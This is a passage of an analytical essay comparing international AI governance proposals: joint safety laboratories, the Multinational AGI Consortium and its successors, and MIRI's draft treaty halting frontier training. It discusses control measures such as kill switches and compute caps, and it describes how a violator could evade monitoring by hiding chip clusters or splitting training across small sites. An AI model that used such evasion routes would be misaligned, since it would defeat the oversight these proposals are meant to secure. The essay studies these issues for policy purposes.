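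It's also uncertain whether the partnership could reach the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of hardware and energy for a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to almost $21 billion. They add that the top companies may pay for several such projects a year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that no coalition of middle powers can match the spending of the big American technology companies, and recommends that they focus on critical and regulated uses, where control and reliability matter more than cost. Defenders of the partnership reply that clever methods can make up for some of the gap, as they did for the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that even a laboratory slightly behind the frontier would give its members bargaining power.

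For safety research alone, being slightly behind the strongest systems may be tolerable. A laboratory with its own fairly advanced models could study their weights without asking a company's permission. This is the best safety argument for a laboratory that builds its own models, since it reduces the access problem, which Ho and colleagues could only propose ways to manage. The argument is weaker if the dangerous behaviour appears first in the strongest systems.

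Belfield's allied partnership is closer to an industrial programme. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares it to the Joint Strike Fighter, an aircraft programme with one lead contractor and subcontractors from several participating countries. The partnership would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips, because other customers would already have ordered the current generation.

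The European Commission's version is much smaller than any of these plans. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised in July 2024 to pool Europe's resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN", as The Next Web (2024) reported. The result is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes as a virtual institute. It is meant to help scientists use AI to make discoveries faster.

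The RAISE pilot receives €107 million, according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*, and another €600 million supports scientists' access to large data centres. Together that is about a fortieth of the lower estimate for the institution the Centre for Future Generations proposes. RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, when the Commission was looking for members of its scientific advisory board (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026). RAISE also covers research into AI itself, so it could grow into something closer to a safety laboratory, and the Centre sees it as a possible research hub for its own plan. *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of a real CERN, with its single large research centre, but its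 main concern is also technological sovereignty.

The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announces a separate competition that will fund one project to train a large European model. The competition's stated aim is to close a strategic gap in advanced AI.

### Publishing safety research

AI safety research is harder to publish than the physics CERN publishes. A paper on the Higgs boson is of little use to an attacker, but some methods that make an AI system safer also make it more capable.

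Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case of safety research that also made AI more useful. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human intentions, and it then helped to turn language models into products like ChatGPT. The Centre's foundational programmes could have similar effects, because a model that reasons more reliably and makes fewer things up is easier to trust but also more useful to hackers.

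Ho and colleagues propose making safety-relevant findings public. As an incentive to join, member states would jointly own other commercially valuable discoveries or receive cheap licenses to them. This rule is sensible where the two kinds of finding are separate, but reinforcement learning from human feedback was both relevant to safety and commercially valuable.

Bengio would keep defensive methods, and any advances in capability that come from them, inside the network. Otherwise, terrorists or a rogue AI with internet access could design attacks to get round a published defence. Defensive systems also have to stay ahead of whatever others can build from published research. The laboratories would still share their work with one another and pass on safe and useful applications, such as medical ones, to universities and industry.

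Secrecy is a serious drawback when the concern is loss of control. A careless developer in any country could cause the harm, and a training method that keeps systems under control protects people only if developers use it. Few outsiders could test a secret method for mistakes. Bengio accepts part of this argument and expects the network to share some safety methods with all countries, including those outside it.

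Secrecy is easier to justify for research on misuse. Attackers can learn from the details of a filter that blocks requests for weapons, and a demonstration that a model can help someone build a weapon may serve as instructions. A joint laboratory could share these findings with vetted developers and governments without publishing them. Publication is probably the better default for methods that keep a model obedient, even if they also make models somewhat more useful, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to find such improvements themselves. A discovery that made models far more capable would be an exception.

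Other proposals would release models as well as findings. An essay in Dhaka Courier on an "Airbus for AI" calls for an international laboratory that trains open-source base models, which anyone could adapt. That would help small countries and independent safety researchers, who could study the weights freely, but criminals could also study them and train away the safeguards. The Centre would restrict access further as models become more dangerous. It would publish the weights of its early models, license the weights of riskier ones to vetted firms, and keep the most dangerous on its own servers, where customers could use them without obtaining a copy.

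Findings are harder to control than models. Under the Centre's plan, managers would assign each programme to a security tier after a three-month trial, before anyone knew what its researchers would discover. Ordinary programmes would run through networks of universities and companies across Europe, and sensitive ones mostly in-house. If researchers in an ordinary interpretability programme found a way to make models much stronger, people at several institutions might know about it before managers could move the work in-house.

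## A single permitted developer: the Multinational AGI Consortium

The joint laboratories that Bengio and others proposed would work alongside existing developers. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) instead proposes that a joint laboratory be the only developer of advanced AI and that governments ban everybody else from developing it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loosely defined term for AI that can match or outperform people at most intellectual work. Andrea Miotti, who worked at the AI company Conjecture and founded the campaign group ControlAI, reworked the idea in several later texts, which divide the work differently.

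### Why only one developer

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that the audits of finished systems proposed in many 2023 papers would come too late, because a system's abilities may grow quickly during training and could become dangerous before anyone tests for them. Governments regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to build one. Control of AI would likewise have to begin before development and continue throughout training, with a way to abort a run that showed signs of dangerous capabilities. They argue that such close and constant oversight requires one central facility. The facility would achieve little if others could train the same systems elsewhere, so a worldwide ban has to accompany it.

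The Hugging Face breach happened before release, which supports the argument for constant oversight. The argument that such oversight requires a single site is weaker, because Trager and colleagues' licences and Amodei's evaluators inside companies allow early control without a monopoly.

A better argument for a monopoly is that unsafe systems tend to win in a competitive market. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to carry a "safety tax", meaning that they are slower to develop or less capable. A developer can also make a system more useful and easier to sell by connecting it to the internet and giving it more computing power, even if this makes it less safe. A regulator could impose the safer design on everyone only if it knew which design was safe, whereas an organisation without rivals could wait until it found out.

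### The four features

The consortium would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

Exclusivity depends on two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, the Frontier Threshold, national governments would closely monitor developers, impose strict reporting requirements and audit them regularly. Above the higher one, the Horizon Threshold, governments would prohibit training by default. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP for the higher threshold and give no figure for the lower one. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, developers would start to need a licence at roughly 10²⁴ FLOP.

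Member states would enforce the ban by ordering cloud-computing providers to block larger training runs. They would also have to control the sale of AI chips and check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues say enforcement needs no new domestic monitoring, because cloud providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons. That is too optimistic, because a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to block its runs, and Google both sells cloud computing and trains frontier models. For the mutual checks, Hausenloy and colleagues point to the IAEA-style plans, which may require inspectors to enter data centres, but the consortium would have no inspectors of its own.

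The research programme is the safety-focused part. Scientists would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was one of the strongest models at the time, and look for designs that people can interpret and whose abilities have known limits. Their first goal would be a provably safe model that matched existing ones. If they reached it, they would slowly build more capable models. If they could not prove that a model was safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

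One candidate design is cognitive emulation, which tries to keep a system predictable by imitating human-like reasoning. Miotti's employer was developing it. Another, the open agency model, separates a system's picture of the world from the parts that plan and act. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that little empirical evidence supports safer designs, and that such systems could not compete with an ordinary model that had more compute. The ban would therefore protect research that companies would otherwise abandon.

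The Multinational AGI Consortium proposal also compares its plan to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals in favor of safer ones. The comparison leaves out that industry could manufacture the substitute chemicals, whereas nobody has yet built a safe substitute for today's AI.

Some of the consortium's discoveries could be dangerous. For example, if its researchers found a way to get the same ability from a much smaller opaque model, anyone who applied the method to the largest existing models could make them far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore have the consortium vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists in member countries.

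Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The consortium would keep its most sensitive hardware off the internet, guard the site with patrols and biometric locks, and divide scientists into groups that know only their own part of the work. Staff would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. They could not move to similar projects after leaving the consortium. A neutral country such as Singapore might host the site.

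Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large programmes can keep secrets. The example is awkward because the project hid its work from the public much better than from its rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, gave the Soviets details of the bomb's design.

A single closed site would also probably make slower progress on safety than many independent groups. Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, although this would be harder to guard and control. The network version resembles Bengio's proposal, except that nobody outside the consortium could compete with it.

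The last feature is collective support. Powerful states such as the United States and China might start the consortium by treaty and promise early on that every country could join. Its first products would probably be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The consortium could share the results with all members at almost no extra cost. If it later built safe general-purpose systems, members would share the economic gains.

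Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, so they propose that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. They expect the other countries to accept this in return for economic benefits and greater safety. But those countries would be giving up their own frontier development for a share in a laboratory they could not enter. Distrust of a similar bargain helped defeat the 1946 atomic plan.

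### Misuse inside and outside the consortium

The proposal gives the consortium a monopoly to prevent loss of control. It addresses misuse mainly as a risk of theft, which the consortium's physical and digital security is meant to guard against.

Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not mean to dismiss the misuse of smaller models. They leave it to ordinary human oversight and evaluation because they describe these models as acting under supervision, not autonomously. That was a fair description of chatbots in 2023, but it does not fit the agents people now use to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

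The ban would still have reduced misuse as a side effect. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in force since 2023 would probably have kept the models that the Russian hackers used off the market. This protection would shrink as algorithms improved, so Hausenloy and colleagues propose lowering the threshold over time. They also propose a monitoring agency to make sure that developers follow the best safety techniques, but do not describe it further.

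### A laboratory that also regulates

In the same month, Miotti and Wasil (2023) gave the consortium more power in *Taking control*, written for the AI Safety Summit that the British government was about to host. Miotti (2025) is the sole author of the current, revised version. The paper mainly criticizes AI companies' voluntary safety policies, which assume that development is safe until tests show otherwise. Under these policies, each company decides how much risk is acceptable and may even break its own policy if it thinks a rival is more dangerous.

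Miotti proposes a consortium that would set two limits on AI systems. Only the consortium could develop systems above the higher limit, the moratorium threshold. For systems between that and the lower limit, the danger threshold, the burden of proof would be reversed, and a company would have to give a regulator affirmative evidence that its system was safe. The regulator could be national or international, but the consortium would have to certify it. This extends the jurisdictional certification proposed by Trager and colleagues by making the certifier a developer.

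A company might show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that bypassing its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. Miotti offers these only as illustrations and acknowledges that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety, so the middle tier could in effect be a second ban until someone works out how.

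The consortium would also maintain an emergency system, or "kill switch". Officials would watch for danger, raise an alarm and order a developer or cloud provider to stop a training run or withdraw a model. They would hold regular drills. In one suggested drill, users have found a prompting technique that turns ChatGPT into a tool for serious cyberattacks, and the government works with OpenAI to take the service offline for a few minutes. Because this drill covers misuse of a commercial model, the kill switch partly fills the gap in the original plan.

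*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, November 2023) put the ban into treaty language. The moratorium threshold starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and the danger threshold at 10²¹. The preamble cites risks from both uncontrolled systems and human misuse. States would prohibit military as well as civilian development above the moratorium threshold, whereas Trager and colleagues exempted military AI. They would ban human-level AI and superintelligence at any level of compute and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. They would also declare where large numbers of advanced chips are and review the thresholds every year.

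The treaty exempts no developer. States would only promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency, mainly to verify compliance. The agency would also research how to control very powerful AI and adjust the thresholds, and it could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The treaty does not specify whether the agency could train systems above the limit before then. If it could not, it would have to learn how to control such systems without one to study. The agency would also judge the evidence of its own readiness, even though it might well want to start building.

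### A Narrow Path separates them

*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's 2024 plan, splits the roles between two institutions. In the first of its three phases, countries pass laws to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they build an international system to keep that ban stable. In the third, they develop a science of intelligence and use it to create powerful AI that remains under human control.

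In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti described an International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the IAEA, that would monitor computing power and check that countries license and supervise their developers. A separate laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would do the most dangerous and potentially most valuable research under tight security.

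Miotti explained GUARD as the plan's positive incentive. Countries that accepted limits and inspections would receive the benefits of research once GUARD had proved them safe. A joint project would also give governments an outlet for competition, making them less tempted to race ahead alone and develop superintelligence. Separating inspection from development also gives the inspectorate less reason to be lenient towards the builder, though this played little part in his explanation, and it is unclear from the plan's summary whether the Commission would inspect GUARD.

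The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a similar division. An international laboratory would be the only place where anyone could develop very high-risk AI, while a separate agency would set standards and monitor countries. No one could build AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed.

GUARD also has a narrower task than the original consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues would have let their laboratory move on to powerful general-purpose systems if it could prove them safe, with no fixed limit on capability. GUARD would aim to build "transformative AI", which people could use as a tool to automate much of their work, and would stop short of superintelligence.

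| Text | Who may develop above the cap | Who checks | Who researches control | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues, October 2023 | The consortium | Member states, through cloud providers and mutual checks | The consortium, perhaps with outside groups | The consortium, apparently |
| *Taking control* | The consortium | The consortium and regulators it certifies | The consortium | The consortium |
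| Miotti's treaty, November 2023 | Nobody, until the agency lifts the ban | States and an international agency | The same agency | The agency, with yearly reviews by states |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | GUARD, short of superintelligence | The Commission, and countries checking one another | GUARD and a wider scientific effort | National licensing laws, with international oversight |

The new plan relies less on a single compute threshold, which Miotti accepts is only a proxy for ability. Governments would also compare AI systems with human remote workers on the same tasks, and treat any system that outperforms them as if it had crossed the threshold. Each data centre would have a limit on its total computing power, so a government that broke the agreement would need to smuggle in chips and train for years, which would give others time to respond.

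Misuse gets more attention here than in the 2023 paper. Miotti expects misuse to remain a problem even after researchers solve control. For example, a much stronger version of AlphaFold would not pursue goals of its own, but someone could use it to design new pathogens. GUARD might therefore release some results only to participating governments.

In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one reader objected that monitoring large data centres would do little to stop improvements in algorithms. Others disputed the plan's rule against AI systems that improve other AI systems. The plan's defenders said the rule covered only systems "found" through mathematical optimisation, not code that people write. Another reader replied that this would cover nearly every useful system, including ChatGPT, because developers find a model's parameters by optimisation. This is correct, so the rule is much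 more restrictive than its defenders suggested.

Another suggestion was to let GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to make the plan more acceptable to industry. This would also give GUARD, which would have a monopoly, a commercial reason to hurry, a pressure Bengio had wanted to keep away from his proposed laboratories.

### Prohibition comes first

By 2026 Miotti was campaigning mainly for a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (*Time*, 23 September), Miotti (2026) urged governments to act immediately instead of waiting for another warning shot. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls for individual countries to prohibit superintelligence first and then build support for an international treaty. In a brief for lawmakers, ControlAI also proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators with authority over companies whose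 models exceed certain compute thresholds or benchmarks of general intelligence. The regulators would enforce standards but not build frontier systems, keeping the separation introduced in the 2024 plan.

The case against relying on companies has also become more concrete. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether its models were too dangerous. Shortly before, the company had said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework.

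### Can a monopoly keep control?

A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps*, an online post about Miotti's treaty, accepts the case for the ban but opposes any exemption for the consortium. The commenter argues that compute needs a cap because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that this is as true of an international laboratory as of OpenAI or the US military. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own projects. If it is higher, the consortium cannot safely exceed it either. The commenter adds that people can accept a rule of "zero exceptions", but few would agree to let a more responsible group build what they may not.

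Hausenloy and colleagues would probably answer that the danger depends on how a developer proceeds as well as how much compute it uses. The consortium would have no rivals, begin with abilities that already exist, and stop whenever it lacked proof of safety. One careful developer also creates fewer chances of failure than a network like Bengio's. But a single laboratory with a 1% chance of losing control each year would have about an 18% chance of losing control within 20 years.

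That would be intolerable if the result were a catastrophe, so the reply works only if the consortium is far more careful than this. Its physical isolation might help, but OpenAI also thought it had isolated its test environment, and a laboratory that wants its systems to do useful science has to let their results out. The commenter is right about the 2023 design, in which the laboratory helped decide whether its own proof was good enough. The objection has less force against GUARD, which has a ceiling, and would have less still if an independent commission had to approve each step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) meets the objection another way, by dropping the laboratory.

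### Who would control the laboratory

A monopoly on the most powerful technology would also give its managers enormous power, and enforcing it would require authority over developers everywhere. When the interviewer raised the risk that this authority would become authoritarian control, Miotti replied that people do not regard the ban on building nuclear weapons at home as tyranny. He argued that if powerful AI spread to everyone, governments would later need much more intrusive surveillance to prevent a disaster, so controlling a few large data centres now would leave people more privacy.

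This is a good answer on surveillance, but it does not settle who would control the laboratory. Miotti accepts that the technology concentrates economic and military power, and presents GUARD as a credible commitment to share the benefits, which is different from sharing control. Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rules and do not say who could dismiss or overrule the consortium's leaders. The Centre for Future Generations worked out such rules for a far less powerful institution.

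*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* builds on earlier plans for centralised control and aims to prevent any single body from using the technology unchecked. An international organisation would control computing resources, but each participating country could monitor dangerous development and halt it. However, this would also let any participant threaten to halt the work to win an unrelated dispute.

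### Political prospects

Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately left political feasibility aside. They imagined that the United States and a few other countries would first ban large training runs at home, and that a treaty would then build on these bans. The timetable in *Taking control* had most of the major AI powers signing within 12 months of the British summit in November 2023. None of them has signed such a treaty, and companies have kept training models far above the proposed cap.

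Support has grown since then for a ban without the consortium. Bills in the United States and Britain would prohibit superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 members of the British Parliament asked Andy Burnham to support the British bill, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A consortium would require more of governments than these bills do, because governments would also have to hand their most advanced AI development to a body they did not control.

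Miotti cites public opinion as a reason for hope. In a 2023 poll that ControlAI commissioned, 78% of British respondents supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI. This shows support for a regulator, but it is weak evidence of whether people would want an international laboratory with a monopoly.

In the interview, Miotti also argued that countries have already agreed to restrain dangerous technologies, citing the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and national bans on human cloning. The convention is a weak precedent, since it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. Cloning had no industry behind it comparable to today's AI companies. The IAEA is the best of the three, but it never took over the weapons programmes of the strongest states, and a consortium would have to take over the programmes of the leading American and Chinese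 AI developers.

Miotti's remaining argument is that if countries do not agree to stop, one may try to force the others, and coercing a nuclear power could mean nuclear war. That is a strong reason to attempt an agreement, but not necessarily this one. Scholefield and colleagues, for instance, propose a treaty that would let existing developers continue as long as they passed their audits. *Local detours on a narrow path* raises a problem for any of these agreements. Regulators in China who were too close to the companies they oversee could miss a violation or let it pass. American regulators could do the same, and under the 2023 design only the other member states would check them.

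## A verified halt with no joint laboratory

By 2026 Miotti was campaigning for a ban with no consortium attached, but his articles left open most of the details of how it would work. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had already worked out such details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025. It contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. A conference version followed in July 2026. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops anyone, including any international laboratory, from training more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades.

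The halt is meant mainly to prevent a misaligned superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the catastrophes that people might cause with AI as a tool, such as wars or engineered pandemics. They don't think it could recover from a system able to disempower it permanently. A halt would also reduce misuse, and they point out that governments with no fear of misalignment might support it for that reason.

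The draft defines superintelligence by ability, as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build one. Inspectors would therefore not have to determine whether a developer was malicious or careless. People could keep using existing models, so the halt would limit how much worse misuse could get but would not end misuse of those models.

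### Two vetoes and a technical body

An Executive Council would govern the coalition. It would begin with the United States and China and could act only when both agreed. Other countries would join the agreement, and some might later join the Council, although MIRI's *Summary* says it may never have more than two members. Scher and colleagues want few voting members so that the coalition can change its rules quickly. They also think a halt is impossible without the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

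The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would do the daily work under a Director-General whom the Council appoints and can recall. Article III gives it seven divisions. One tracks chips and their manufacture, one checks how data centres use them, and one, called Research Controls, decides which research is too dangerous. The other four collect information from governments and whistleblowers, conduct technical reviews, manage administration and finance, and handle legal compliance.

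Each Council member can veto the CTB's decisions. This makes the halt hard to weaken, because either government can refuse to raise a threshold, but also hard to tighten. The Director-General can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, also needs both votes. Either government could therefore block a visit to its own territory, though a refusal would make the other very suspicious. To partly compensate, the draft has both countries run their own verification with their intelligence services and requires the CTB to give them everything it learns.

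This draft would put American and Chinese inspectors inside the same training facility, whereas Trager and colleagues would keep foreign inspectors away from companies to protect secrets. A halt probably makes joint inspection easier to accept, since the training runs inspectors saw would be far below the frontier and could use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues still list leaks and the loss of the American lead as drawbacks. They would allow more automated checks and less physical access at military and intelligence data centres, which might make those sites the best places to cheat.

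### The limits in numbers

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same threshold above which Hausenloy and colleagues would give their consortium a monopoly. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, used about three times as much compute in training. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show the CTB its code, data and compute estimate before starting. An American and a Chinese inspector, on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The CTB would then monitor the run and could order a pause. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

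A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers post-training, which is further training after a model's initial run. It applies mainly to models that exist when the agreement takes effect. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had published the weights. Nobody can recall published weights, but the limit could stop people from greatly improving those models.

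The coalition would also monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs 990 trillion operations per second in a number format common in AI training. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips, but those with smaller clusters might have to move them into a shared facility and use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are.

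Sixteen H100s together perform 16 × 990 × 10¹² ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would take about 63 million seconds, or two years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The table gives the time for clusters of different sizes at the same speed per chip.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
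| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

In one week, an undeclared cluster of legal size could therefore complete a training run that needs approval. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless. But the same cluster could pass the post-training limit in about ten weeks, so someone could secretly make substantial changes to a powerful model with public weights. Only the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is impractical to break with so few chips.

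A data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the highest limit in an afternoon, so occasional visits would not be enough. The draft calls for continuous on-site verification. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power use, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

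Governments could locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s from its size and power use, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be very hard to find. Article V gives countries 120 days to bring every covered cluster into a declared facility, while an appendix more realistically allows two years for the smallest ones. The appendix also estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If 1,000 of these were in one hidden building, they could break the ban in 12 days.

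A violator could also divide a run among many small sites. With perfect cooperation, 100 sites with 16 chips each would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. The draft forbids this by counting chips that work on one task as a single cluster wherever they are, but an inspector would have to notice the connection. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) addresses this problem, which suggests that the team does not consider the 16-chip rule sufficient by itself.

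### Researchers as an inspection target

All of these limits are based on the assumption that training a model of a given ability will keep requiring the same amount of computation. Better algorithms have historically cut that requirement to about a third each year. If that continued for three years, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 chips to 16 ÷ 3³, or about 0.6 of a chip, to offer the same protection. By then, 16 chips could do in 27 days what had taken them two years.

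Scher and colleagues conclude that if only computation were limited, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold, as much as nearly two years of average progress. Other approaches to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

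The draft would restrict four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training outside monitored facilities, more efficient AI chips, and better ways of making those chips. Research Controls would ban some of this work and let the rest continue under monitoring. Countries could not fund, publish or teach the banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

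Inspectors in most earlier designs visit data centres, companies or regulators, but here they would also visit researchers. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from banned research. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because few people have the skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A wider group of about 70,000 people attends the main AI conferences.

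The list of approved training methods would provide another check. If inspectors found an unknown algorithm in a medium-sized run, they would have evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

Even so, people are harder to monitor than chips, because a handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips and nothing similar limits the supply of ideas. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might go unnoticed. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. The estimate of 5,000 people may become less useful too, since AI agents that do part of the research would let a small secret team achieve more.

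Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that each algorithmic advance makes the chips that escape a halt more dangerous. He considers this one of the main obstacles to any slowdown. How long a halt could last would then depend on how fast research continued in secret and how many chips inspectors had missed.

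### Who would do the safety research

None of the seven divisions does safety research. The only joint research elsewhere in the treaty is in Article VII, which has the CTB work on better technology for verifying how people use chips. Article XIII lets the CTB test new models to decide whether the thresholds need revision. Article IV allows it to grant exceptions for safety evaluations, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, but does not make it responsible for doing any.

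Shared safety research appears only in an appendix, which describes six stages through which countries might reach an agreement and eventually build superintelligence safely. In the first stage, governments set aside resources for international safety research. In the fifth, after the halt has begun, the world works on alignment, misuse, economic disruption and concentrated power. Scher and colleagues call the stages a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

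The lack of a joint laboratory is surprising, because the halt is meant to give researchers time to solve alignment. Carlsmith's essay suggests this may be because an agreement that only stops development is simpler to design than one that also runs safety research and approves the next step forward. Approval requires an international body to judge advanced systems, which is difficult unless countries share algorithms and other secrets. But Carlsmith warns that if some development continues despite the halt, these questions could become urgent quite quickly.

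Universities, companies and national institutes would presumably do the safety research under the treaty's restrictions. They could study the internal workings of existing models, some of which are already more capable than anything the treaty would let them train. New training methods would be harder to study. Research Controls might well have restricted reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, because it also made models more useful. A researcher who wanted to try a new alignment method above 10²² FLOP would need the CTB to approve the method or grant an exception.

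The draft sets no end date, and its articles contain no test for ending the halt. The accompanying paper suggests several possible conditions:

- an alignment research field that has solved problems successfully for years
- agreement among experts that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious AI development project under global monitoring

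Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Under the misuse condition, solving alignment would not be enough to restart development. The last condition brings back something like Hausenloy and colleagues' consortium, but only after the safety problem that their consortium was supposed to solve is largely solved. This order avoids trusting one laboratory with an unsolved problem, but it leaves no organisation responsible for solving it. The Council, which would decide when the conditions were met, also consists of the two countries with most to gain from resuming.

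### Surveillance, abuse and force

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that centralises chips, monitors training and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company may build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They note that governments already inspect nuclear sites, control exports and restrict some nuclear research. They also argue that narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse.

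This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close and would obey whoever built it. It does less for a researcher whose government uses the treaty as an excuse to watch or silence critics. The draft protects whistleblowers and lets a researcher's home country observe foreign interviews, but it mostly relies on governments to check one another. When MIRI announced the draft, it promised a later post about authoritarianism. Carlsmith also worries about power, particularly under agreements that centralise AI development. The MIRI draft avoids some of that danger, at least until the halt ends, because it creates no joint laboratory.

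Scher and colleagues agree that banning research is normally a bad idea. They defend a ban here because progress comes from both computation and algorithms, so if only one were limited, the other could still drive progress. Like Miotti, they think that acting now would avoid more intrusive monitoring later. Precedents include the American rule, in force since 1946, that certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it. That rule's legality remains uncertain. In 1979 the government dropped a case against a magazine that planned to publish how the hydrogen bomb works, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech.

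Some critics of a halt would rather build defences, as Bengio's network of laboratories would. Scher and colleagues answer mainly with examples of misuse. They argue that some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may always favour the attacker. Even where defenders might eventually win, as in cybersecurity, attackers could have capable AI before anyone has repaired the most important systems.

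Article XII, the draft's most dangerous provision, would allow a country to sabotage or bomb facilities that were developing superintelligence if sanctions and diplomacy failed, including facilities in countries outside the agreement. The other members would promise not to retaliate, but that is unlikely to reassure a nuclear power whose data centres another country wants to destroy. The Council would review each attack, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues spell out the use of force because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. They stress that force must stop once the threat is gone.

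### Support and criticism in 2026

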